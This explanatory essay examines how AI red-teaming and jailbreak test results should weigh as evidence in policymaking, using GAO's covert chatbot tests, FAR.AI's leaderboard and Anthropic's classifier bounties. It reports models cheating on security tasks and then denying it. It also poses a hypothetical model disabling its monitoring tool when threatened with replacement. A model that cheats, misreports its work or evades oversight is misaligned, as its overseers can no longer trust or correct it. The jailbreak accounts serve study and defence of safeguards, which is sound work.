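# When adversarial testing results count as evidence for AI policymaking

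## What is adversarial testing, and how do its results reach policymakers?

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave in order to learn about it. The tester may be a chemist typing questions into a chatbot for an afternoon, or a program that sends several hundred thousand prompts. Much of this work targets safeguards, such as trained refusal, filters and account suspension, which should stop the system from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent.

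Governments increasingly rely on these tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body set up in November 2023, had evaluated over 30 advanced models by the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, government scientists assess the risks of unreleased models under a programme that has expanded to include Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, as Rozen and Godoy reported in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. A 2026 executive order adds classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to the most powerful models 30 days before their planned release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

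Adversarial testing methods are unsettled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as a pillar of AI risk assessment but warns that red teams sometimes fail to find vulnerabilities. In December 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing, where participants acknowledged that the field had no best practices.

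### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours from there to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, where red meant the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency brought the idea to computing, using red teams to assess the security of classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same job. A closely related practice is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses.

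Red teaming a network usually has a clear end point, because the tester either gains access or does not. The term became more ambiguous when it moved to AI, since people can disagree about what counts as breaking a chatbot. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Friedler, Singh and colleagues write in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that nearly every expert conversation there centered on what red teaming includes.

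Two months later President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order added that testers "most often" use adversarial methods, which leaves room for testing without an adversary. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this was broader than the usual meaning in security. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but Majumdar and colleagues give a working definition that is nearly the same sentence. They also think that AI developers have narrowed red teaming from questioning a plan at every stage to looking for flaws in a finished model.

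### One test from start to finish

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares the safeguards on four leading models of the time. It is a useful example because the steps are easy to see.

Testers start with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and effort they bring. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's own toolkit and wants help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. A different threat model, such as one that assumes a team of specialists working for months, would have produced a different test.

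The next part of a test is its goals, the particular things the system should not do. The DEF CON organisers set 21, including getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number and getting it to claim to be a licensed therapist. Fixed goals make results comparable, but Friedler and colleagues note that they also kept participants from finding kinds of failure the organisers had not already thought of.

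To attack the models, FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software that recombined them, and ran the resulting prompts against all four models under the same conditions. Human experts tend to work more gradually. *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes experts who probe a model ad hoc, settle on the inputs that work best, and then have a language model write hundreds or thousands of variations.

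A judge, which can be a person or a program, decides which responses count as successes. At DEF CON, the judges accepted about half of what participants submitted. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which covered 7,826 harmful goals, used a panel of three AI models to re-examine every apparent success and decide by majority vote. This recheck filters out false positives, but it cannot recover real successes that the first judge missed because it does not re-examine apparent failures.

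Finally, FAR.AI reported how much an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain cost $58, and one for cyber alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

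Those prices depend on every earlier choice. When FAR.AI considered attackers with real jailbreaking expertise, the number of universal jailbreaks rose tenfold for some models. Setting the threshold at half the requests instead of three quarters could only have lowered the prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists factors that can significantly change what a red team finds, including who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

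### Ability, safeguards and unprompted behaviour

"Red teaming" covers tests of three different things. CSET observes that people often use the term interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means finding out what a system can do.

The first is ability. The UK AI Security Institute had people without a scientific background write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. This difference is called uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system over what was already available. Safeguards can hide a model's ability, so testers sometimes use a version with fewer safeguards.

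A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections hold under deliberate attack. It does not by itself establish that the model could do anything dangerous without them. The UK institute cautions that, in its own jailbreak results, a model's compliance with a harmful request does not show that the answer was accurate or that a novice could use it. Serious misuse requires both a capable model and a failed safeguard, and neither predicts the other well. When the institute compared models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to attack, differences in scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

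In tests of unprompted behaviour, the tester gives the system an ordinary task, often one that leaves a dishonest shortcut open, and watches what it does. No human plays the attacker. The UK institute ran such tests with computer-security tasks and caught all five leading models it examined breaking the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that fewer than half admitted it when questioned. Such a finding calls for a different remedy from a jailbreak, because better filters against malicious users don't stop a system from cheating on an ordinary task.

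### What a result looks like

The simplest result is a transcript of one exchange in which the system did something it should not have. It shows that the behavior can happen, but not how often.

An attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as reached, but definitions vary. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gives the "chance of a break within one attempt". In November 2026, that chance was 6.2% for attacks seeking help with biological weapons from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker who can try repeatedly has a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

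Testers can also measure how much effort an attack takes. The UK institute tested two models, released six months apart, for biological misuse. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak. The later one required over 7 hours and a newly invented attack. The testers succeeded both times, so a list of successes alone would have shown no change. FAR.AI's dollar prices also measure effort.

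A test has a clean result when testers find no failure, as in FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI declines to call those models secure because its search showed only that they withstood the attacks it ran.

### How results reach government

Results travel to officials and legislators by several routes, and they lose different amounts of detail on the way.

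- Developers publish results in their own reports, where, FAR.AI complains, they usually compare a model with its predecessor and not with any common standard.
- Government test bodies pass findings to ministries and companies directly, and until its first trends report the UK AI Security Institute had mainly done so out of public view.
- Auditors run tests of their own, as the US Government Accountability Office did for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on covert attempts against four chatbots.
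- Campaign groups and research nonprofits publish tests alongside the policies they favour; FAR.AI released its leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards.
- Researchers perform attacks live in front of legislators, including members of the US Congress.
- Witnesses at hearings describe findings in testimony, usually in summary.

Companies also report on each other's models. *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes one case. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had discovered a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic worked with the government on a system to detect and block jailbreak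 attempts.

### From a working attack to a rule

An argument that runs from a test result to a regulation has to pass through five claims.

1. This attack worked. Somebody got the harmful output at least once, from one version of one system.
2. It works again. Another tester, on another day, gets the same result.
3. It works often. A substantial share of attempts succeed.
4. It happens in the world. People outside the laboratory do this, and do harm that they could not otherwise have done.
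5. A rule would reduce it.

Each claim needs its own evidence. In the Fable 5 case, the first claim was not really disputed. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and argued that it gave no more help with malicious activity than other publicly available models. If that was right, the fourth and fifth claims were in doubt, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used another model. FAR.AI argues more generally that someone refused by one model will probably try several, so security depends heavily on the available model with the weakest safeguards. This argument holds only to the extent that the less protected model is capable enough to help.

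How far a test result should change a policymaker's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds on 95 of every 100 evenings when the house is on fire, and on 1 of every 100 evenings when it is not, because of burnt toast. The alarm is 95 times as likely to sound when there is a fire as when there is none, so the likelihood ratio is 95.

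Where belief ends up depends also on where it started. Say fires break out on one evening in 10,000. This is the base rate, how often an event occurs in a stated population. A million evenings will include 100 fires, and the alarm will sound for 95 of them. It will also sound on 9,999 of the 999,900 evenings without a fire. So of 10,094 alarms, 95 mean fire, or about 1 in 106. In general:

odds after the result = likelihood ratio × odds before it

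The alarm has made a fire roughly a hundred times more probable than it was, and toast is still by far the better bet.

An alarm's silence is also informative if the alarm works. This one stays silent on 5 of 100 evenings with a fire and 99 of 100 without, so its silence reduces the odds of a fire about twentyfold. An alarm with a flat battery is silent whether or not there is a fire, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its silence isn't evidence either way. The owner can check whether the alarm works by holding a smoking match under it. Similarly, AI testers can run their procedure on a positive control, a system they know has the fault, to measure how often the procedure detects it.

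By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. If skilled testers with enough time can get through both strong and weak safeguards, a successful jailbreak has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and hardly helps distinguish a well-defended system from a badly defended one. The time the testers needed is far more informative. They are much more likely to succeed in ten minutes with a publicly known trick if the safeguards are weak, and more likely to need seven hours and a new technique if the safeguards are strong.

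## What does one successful attack prove?

A successful attack proves that something can happen without showing how often it does. This is enough to refute a claim that it is impossible, but rarely enough to settle what a government should do about it.

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, released the results of covert tests of four chatbots, all of which had produced plans for a terrorist attack. Mascaro (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, that Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the study, promised hearings the same day. The tests are a useful example because there were so few of them, and because GAO took more care than most testers in choosing the systems and checking the answers.

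### How GAO ran the tests

After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing that would kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid that would do economic damage. It selected the four most popular platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini), and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The developers did not know about the tests. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators ran the experiment once on each platform.

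Random assignment does less here than it would in a medical trial. It did keep investigators from giving a platform the scenario they expected it to fail. But there are only six ways to assign four platforms to two scenarios, with two platforms in each. If two platforms were weaker than the others on every subject, there was a one-in-six chance that both would get the bombing scenario, and an observer would then have wrongly concluded that chatbots guard against grid attacks better than bombings.

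*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary by a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, gives the fullest public account of the procedure outside GAO's own. Investigators opened individual subscriber accounts, posing as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started on free accounts and later paid for three of the four services to get higher usage limits. They began with prompts prepared in advance from published sources, but these failed on every platform. They then improvised, building each message on the system's last answer. Each test would end once the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four tests took less than 12 hours.

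If GAO had stopped after the prepared prompts, it would have reported clean results for the same four systems in the same month. A finding can therefore depend heavily on the tester's persistence.

Brinsa reports that investigators then checked the information they had been given by consulting a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies, visiting some of the suggested locations, and looking into whether buying the materials would trigger reporting requirements. They didn't build anything or carry out an attack, and GAO acknowledged that it could not verify every step. GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out plans based on the information. An attack's success would also depend on the weather, the traffic and the police.

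GAO published the results under the letters A to D, also assigned at random, so readers cannot match a plan to a company. It withheld the prompts too.

All four companies replied, and their letters are more useful than such letters usually are. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings, Mascaro reports. It also objected to any comparison between the models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Google answered that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and mentioned the work that remains. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release.

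### What the successes refute

One successful attack disproves the claim that a safeguard always holds, but how much people learn from it depends on whether they believed that claim. The companies were not defending it. Anthropic told GAO that it layers its safeguards because it assumes an attacker can defeat any one of them, FedScoop reports. Anyone who knew that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested would have predicted GAO's result, and should have learned little from the fact that the safeguards failed. The result was more informative for a legislator who had assumed that users could not get around a model's refusal.

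The more useful part of GAO's finding is how little the attackers used. One successful attack sets an upper limit on the resources an attack requires, because the easiest method needs no more than the one that worked. GAO used ordinary accounts, less than 12 hours per platform and what it calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". Anyone with the same means and more skill could do at least as well. If specialists had succeeded after months of work, the limit would have been far higher, and policymakers would have learned about far fewer potential attackers.

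The tests suggest that in spring 2026, a determined amateur could get past the safeguards on the four most popular chatbots and obtain usable information on at least one violent subject. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because no amateurs took part. The testers were federal investigators posing as amateurs, and they had consulted experts and collected published prompts before they began. GAO also cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. But the techniques were common, so it seems likely that a patient amateur could do the same.

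The claim is also about getting a plan, not carrying one out. Some safeguards act after the answer has been sent, such as suspending an account. Brinsa reports that after testing ended, one company suspended the investigators' account, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. A real attacker would still have had the text. A test that ends at the plan cannot show whether the company would also have warned anyone, or whether the warning would have come in time.

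Several other conclusions are tempting and do not follow.

The tests provide no basis for ranking the companies. Outsiders know the platforms only by letter, but publishing the names would hardly help. Platforms A and B faced a different task from C and D, and two platforms that faced the same task had one run each, both successful, so there is no difference to rank. If one of them had resisted the attack, the difference might have come from the platform or from how well one investigator improvised that day.

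GAO's results also don't describe the chatbots that people use today. About seven months passed between the April assignment and the report's release, and ABC News reports that all four companies say they have improved their models and safeguards since, but those statements are not test results. A reader who discounts GAO's finding because the models have changed, and then trusts the companies that the change was for the better, has no measurement to rely on. Only rerunning the test would show whether the models and safeguards have improved.

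GAO concluded that misuse of this technology is "a growing risk to national and economic security". It may have other grounds for saying the risk is growing, but a single round of four covert tests can't show this, because the results would look the same whether the risk was rising, level or falling. Hassan went further, saying that if Congress does not act, it is "a question of when — not if" somebody will use AI to carry out a major attack. That forecast needs evidence about how many people outside the laboratory try to carry out such attacks and what happens when they do.

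### The arithmetic of one success and of four

A single success puts some limit on how rare success can be, provided it came from a single attempt. An attempt here has to mean a whole campaign, which is one tester's sustained effort against a system. Each step in a campaign depends on the last, so the campaign counts as one trial however many messages it contains.

Suppose a campaign succeeds with probability *p*. If *p* were below 5%, success in a single campaign would be improbable enough, by the usual convention, to reject that hypothesis. One success in one campaign therefore puts *p* above 5%, at 95% confidence. This is only a lower bound, so the attack could still work every time.

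With *n* campaigns that all succeed, the chance of such a run is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The lower bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For GAO's four successes in four campaigns, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.473, or about 47%. If the true success rate were 47%, four straight successes would occur just under 5% of the time. To raise the bound above 90%, GAO would have needed 29 successes in 29 campaigns.

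The 47% bound assumes that the four platforms are alike, but four different companies built them, and GAO set them two different tasks. Without that assumption, 47% is still a valid lower bound on the *average* across the platforms, because for any given average, the chance of four successes is greatest when all four probabilities are equal. It is not a valid bound for any particular platform. If attacks always succeeded on three platforms and succeeded 6% of the time on the fourth, GAO's results would occur 6% of the time, which is not rare enough to reject that possibility. Each platform had only one campaign, so the lower bound for each is only 5%.

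The campaigns also have to be independent. If investigators learned a trick on one chatbot and used it on the others, the later successes were partly repeats of the first. In the extreme case, where one lucky discovery worked on all four, the four successes would count as one and the bound would drop back to 5%.

GAO's design does meet the condition that people most often neglect, a known number of tries. GAO chose the platforms by popularity, ran each test once, and set the 24-hour limit in advance, so a test could have failed. The bounds therefore apply to success within 24 working hours. The more striking figure of 12 hours came only from the results.

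By contrast, a jailbreak screenshot posted online may come from a trick that rarely works. If a trick works once in a thousand attempts and 3,000 people each try it once, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them succeeds and has a screenshot to post. That screenshot looks just like one from a trick that works every time. When nobody knows how many attempts were made, neither the 5% bound nor the 47% bound holds, and no other lower bound above zero can be put on the success rate. The existence proof still holds, since the trick worked at least once.

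Even in GAO's case, the bounds apply only to these two subjects, which GAO chose with experts' help rather than at random from all the dangerous subjects a person might ask about. They don't apply to biological weapons, for example, where a developer may have put more of its effort.

### One per cent of responses and every campaign

Brinsa reports from OpenAI's reply letter that the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three (0.9%) that fell short of its current policy expectations. That seems to contradict GAO, which counted its ChatGPT campaign as a success, along with the other three. Officials would think the safeguards nearly perfect if they read only OpenAI's figure, and useless if they read only GAO's.

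Both figures can be right, because OpenAI's is a share of responses and GAO's is a share of campaigns. An attacker needs only one working plan and can ignore the refusals that came before it.

The number of responses explains much of the gap. If each response independently had a 3 in 325 (0.9%) chance of falling short, the chance that at least one would do so in a conversation of 325 responses would be 1 − (1 − 3/325)^325, or about 95%.

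In a real campaign, though, each attempt can depend on the earlier ones. The investigators used each answer to shape their next message, so an earlier refusal could help produce a later lapse. The percentage of bad responses also depends on when investigators stop. If they stop at the first success, a platform that fails quickly will have few refusals on record, while one that resists for longer may have hundreds. The second platform will have a lower rate of bad responses, which is a reasonable measure of resistance, but the campaign success rate will be one out of one for both.

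Answers that are each acceptable can also add up to a plan. A customer might ask a shop assistant when the shop closes, which door the staff leave by and when the takings go to the bank. Each question has innocent uses, but together the answers could help someone plan a robbery. A reviewer who marks the answers one at a time may pass them all. GAO judged the information as a whole and called it viable, so some of the 322 responses that met OpenAI's policy may have contributed to that judgment. The two organisations also applied different standards, since a company's policy may permit answers that a bomb squad commander would want withheld.

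Representatives of one company, which FedScoop does not name, gave GAO a similar breakdown. They said that of more than 300 prompts, a third drew benign answers, a third drew refusals and a third drew redirections towards something less harmful. Those thirds add up to the whole, so the answers GAO was looking for must have been either counted as benign or few enough to be lost in rounding. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said the company was "almost showing off their safeguards", but he concluded that the safeguards had not worked, because GAO got what it wanted.

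Walsh uses the right unit for an attacker who keeps trying. The response rate is still useful because it indicates how much resistance the attacker met, and a company can watch for accounts that receive a hundred refusals in a day.

### When a success is not a success

Everything so far assumes that the successes were real. A response can look alarming but be useless to an attacker because it is vague or wrong.

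This was a serious problem in early jailbreak research, where many judges checked little more than whether the model had refused. Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, followed up a published claim that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. They found that the model did answer, but its answers were of little use. They built a judge that gives a refusal zero and scores every other response on how specific and convincing it is. They also found that attacks that got past a model's refusals tended to make it less capable.

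A "convincing" answer may still be wrong, and few researchers can check whether a recipe for a weapon works. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, including school mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. The attacks overcame the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, and the drop varied widely even between attacks with similar success rates. The models in both studies are long out of date, so the size of the drop is not a reliable guide to current ones. It remains true that a tester who has not checked the content of an answer has shown only that the system stopped refusing.

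GAO did check, and experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, Walsh told FedScoop. The checks also found mistakes. Mascaro reports that one plan had the roads in the wrong place and that in another, high walls would have made the targets hard to see. How much such mistakes matter depends on who is reading. Anyone who visits the site will notice a wall, but a beginner may be unable to spot an error in the chemistry, and the chatbot's help would make the most difference to beginners.

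Errors by the judge also weaken the evidence, especially when there is only one trial. Suppose a judge wrongly counts one in twenty failed campaigns as a success. An attack that never works then has a 5% chance of scoring one out of one, so the lower bound on the success rate falls to zero. Four out of four is stronger evidence. Even if the judge wrongly counts one failure in five as a success, the bound drops only from 47% to about 34%. An attacker's own claim of success is a poor substitute for a judge's decision, as the many rejected submissions at DEF CON showed.

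### Compared with what?

GAO concedes that the information it obtained "wasn't new". It is concerned because the platforms turned existing information into viable plans within hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. That is a claim about uplift, and it may well be true. The figure of hours comes from GAO's four tests, but the estimate of weeks or months cannot have come from them, because all four used a chatbot and nobody tried to write the same plans without one.

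To measure uplift, GAO would have needed a second group to work on the same scenarios under the same time limit without a chatbot, and experts to judge both sets of plans without knowing which group had produced them. If nearly everyone in the second group also produced a viable plan, the chatbots' plans would be about as probable with uplift as without it, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. If nobody did, the same four plans would be strong evidence of uplift. The UK AI Security Institute's virus study had such a group, so it could measure uplift. GAO's tests leave the uplift for bombs and substations unknown.

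Comparison matters even more when the claim is about why a system did something. The output of a jailbreak is a concern regardless of what caused it. But researchers studying scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, have to establish a motive or something like one, and a transcript alone is seldom enough to do that.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau, Dubois and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes and read human traits into their animals, and that scheming researchers risk doing the same. The best-known anecdote from that period concerns Washoe, a chimpanzee taught some sign language, who saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Admirers thought she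 had coined a word. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had run his own ape-language project, pointed out that she might just have named the water and then the bird. Deciding between the two readings requires a record of all the other times Washoe made two signs in a row, including the nonsensical pairs that nobody retold.

The equivalent for an AI system is to run the same situation again with the supposed motive removed. Suppose a model learns in a test that its operators plan to replace it, and then switches off a monitoring tool in 30 out of 100 runs. This looks like self-preservation. The testers then delete the message about replacement, change nothing else, and the model switches off the tool in 28 out of 100 runs. The behaviour is real in both cases and the operators should fix it, but the threat of replacement had little to do with it. A more likely cause is the tool itself, which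 might have been slowing down the task. If the second figure were 2 out of 100, the result would support the self-preservation explanation, because the test could have counted against it.

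## What does a test that finds no failure prove?

A test that finds no failure puts an upper bound on how often the system fails under the test's conditions. It does not show that the system is secure, and the bound is often higher than people might assume.

Breaking into a computer system shows that it is insecure, but Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no observation can show that a system is secure. A system that nobody has broken into may still have a weakness that nobody has found.

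The same asymmetry affects rules. Suppose a regulator requires every chatbot to run a certain filter, claiming that chatbots without it are insecure. To prove the regulator wrong, a critic would have to show that some chatbot is secure without the filter, but nobody can show that any chatbot is secure. A newly discovered attack can therefore justify adding a countermeasure, but no observation can justify removing one, so requirements pile up. Herley's main example is passwords. He found no evidence that the standard advice improves outcomes, and following it can be absurd. Learning a different random password for each of 100 accounts would be like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

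Claiming only that a safeguard improves security doesn't help. Lifeboats make a difference to passengers only when a ship sinks, so equal outcomes on ships with and without them don't prove that lifeboats are useless. Herley proposes stating in advance when the safeguard should make a visible difference. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he advises managers to describe the evidence that would convince them they were wrong.

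AI developers can measure how often a chatbot fails against a stated set of attacks, though nobody can test whether it will always be secure. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced AI models that act as filters, checking what users send and what the chatbot answers. Anthropic ran 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts against a model with and without the filters. The prompts worked 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. If the two rates had been equal, the result would have counted against the filters, at least for attacks of that kind.

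### The rule of three

If a system fails on each prompt with probability *p*, and the prompts are independent, it gets through *n* prompts without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

There is a simpler version for large *n*. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3:

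upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described it in a medical journal in 1983, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI.

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that fails on an average of one in 1,000 prompts would still pass the test 59% of the time (0.999^520). Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

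### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur also works out how far a clean result should change someone's mind. She compares two hypotheses: that a model fails at some rate *p*, and that it fails at half that rate, because a 50% reduction in harm is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*

A ratio below 1 counts against the higher rate. For 520 prompts and a rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so a person who initially gave each hypothesis a 50% chance would now give the higher rate a 44% chance. The table applies the same formula, and the corresponding formula for exactly one failure, to a range of rates.

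| Higher failure rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 prompts | Belief in the higher rate after a clean result (from 50%) | Belief after exactly one failure (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 49% | 66% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 49.9% | 67% |

In a 520-prompt test, a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight as evidence when the failure rate is about 0.133%, or 1 in 750. A single failure is stronger evidence below that rate, and a clean result is stronger above it. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so for a test of 100,000 prompts it would be about 1 in 144,000.

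In the top two rows, even one failure makes the higher rate *less* believable, because a model that fails on 1% of prompts should fail about five times in 520. Finding one failure therefore favours the safer model, and finding none favours it more.

Kaur's result also depends on comparing two models that both fail sometimes. If the rival claim is that a model never fails, one genuine failure refutes it, and no clean result, however large the test, can support it as strongly. Herley's asymmetry therefore still holds for claims of "never", but clean results can support claims about failure rates.

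A clean result is weak evidence about very rare failures, because it is almost equally likely under both hypotheses. To cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold, a tester needs 458 prompts if that rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 460,514 if it is 0.001%. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum. With that many, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. A failure rate that low would hardly matter for rude answers, but it could matter a great deal for help with a weapon that might kill thousands. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger test sets. She does not say which harms are this rare, because nobody has good measurements of how often they occur.

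All of these figures depend on assumed rates and independent trials. Trials are usually not fully independent, because people write test prompts in families from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse similar ones. A standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Programs can send far more than 100,000 prompts, but if those prompts are variations on a few ideas, they amount to fewer independent trials.

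### Why a campaign counts once

A human expert's campaign counts as one trial, as in GAO's tests, even if it includes a hundred messages, because each message depends on the last reply. If the expert fails, the upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 95%. Treating the hundred messages as separate trials would give 3%. Kaur calls counting messages this way the most likely misuse of her method in the evaluator's favour. A second trial requires a different tester to start again without knowing anything about the first attempt.

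A single campaign that finds no failure can still be strong evidence if campaigns of that kind usually break weak systems and usually fail against strong ones. Suppose they break 90% of badly defended systems and 10% of well-defended ones. A clean result is then one-ninth as likely for a badly defended system as for a well-defended one, a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1). At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence. If the campaigns break 90% of badly defended systems and 85% of well-defended ones, the ratio is only two-thirds. Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the point, and real ones are scarce.

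### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic tested its filters with human attackers as well as automated attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the company's announcement, describes a two-month programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To qualify, an attack had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which described a universal jailbreak.

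In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

The two groups attacked different systems, so the public's results don't prove the first testers wrong. The first version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it safer but useless as a product. The second refused barely more of it than an unprotected model. The public also got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer counted, while the earlier testers usually got one round of feedback and one retry.

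The results would have been consistent even if the systems and rules had been identical. Counting each active participant as one campaign, no successes in 183 gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the success rate. One success in 339 is 0.3%, well below that bound. If every campaign had a 1 in 339 chance of success, a group of 183 people would find nothing 58% of the time. "Thousands of hours" sounds like stronger evidence because hours are easy to mistake for trials. The calculation treats participants as interchangeable, so it provides little evidence about attackers with more skill or patience than the people Anthropic recruited.

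*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of a redesigned system. Testers in a bounty programme sent it 569,000 queries, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on every question. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Testers also found no universal jailbreak in the next version, after 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. That result is weaker evidence than the hours suggest, because testers of this kind had already missed flaws that others could find.

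Whether a test found a failure can also depend on what the tester meant to test. In Anthropic's original two-month programme, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not count it, because it traced the problem to a mistake in installing the filters that let through some text the filters had flagged. Excluding the report makes sense in a test of the filters, but a faulty installation is also a failure for an official who wants to know whether the public could get dangerous answers from the whole system.

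### Positive controls

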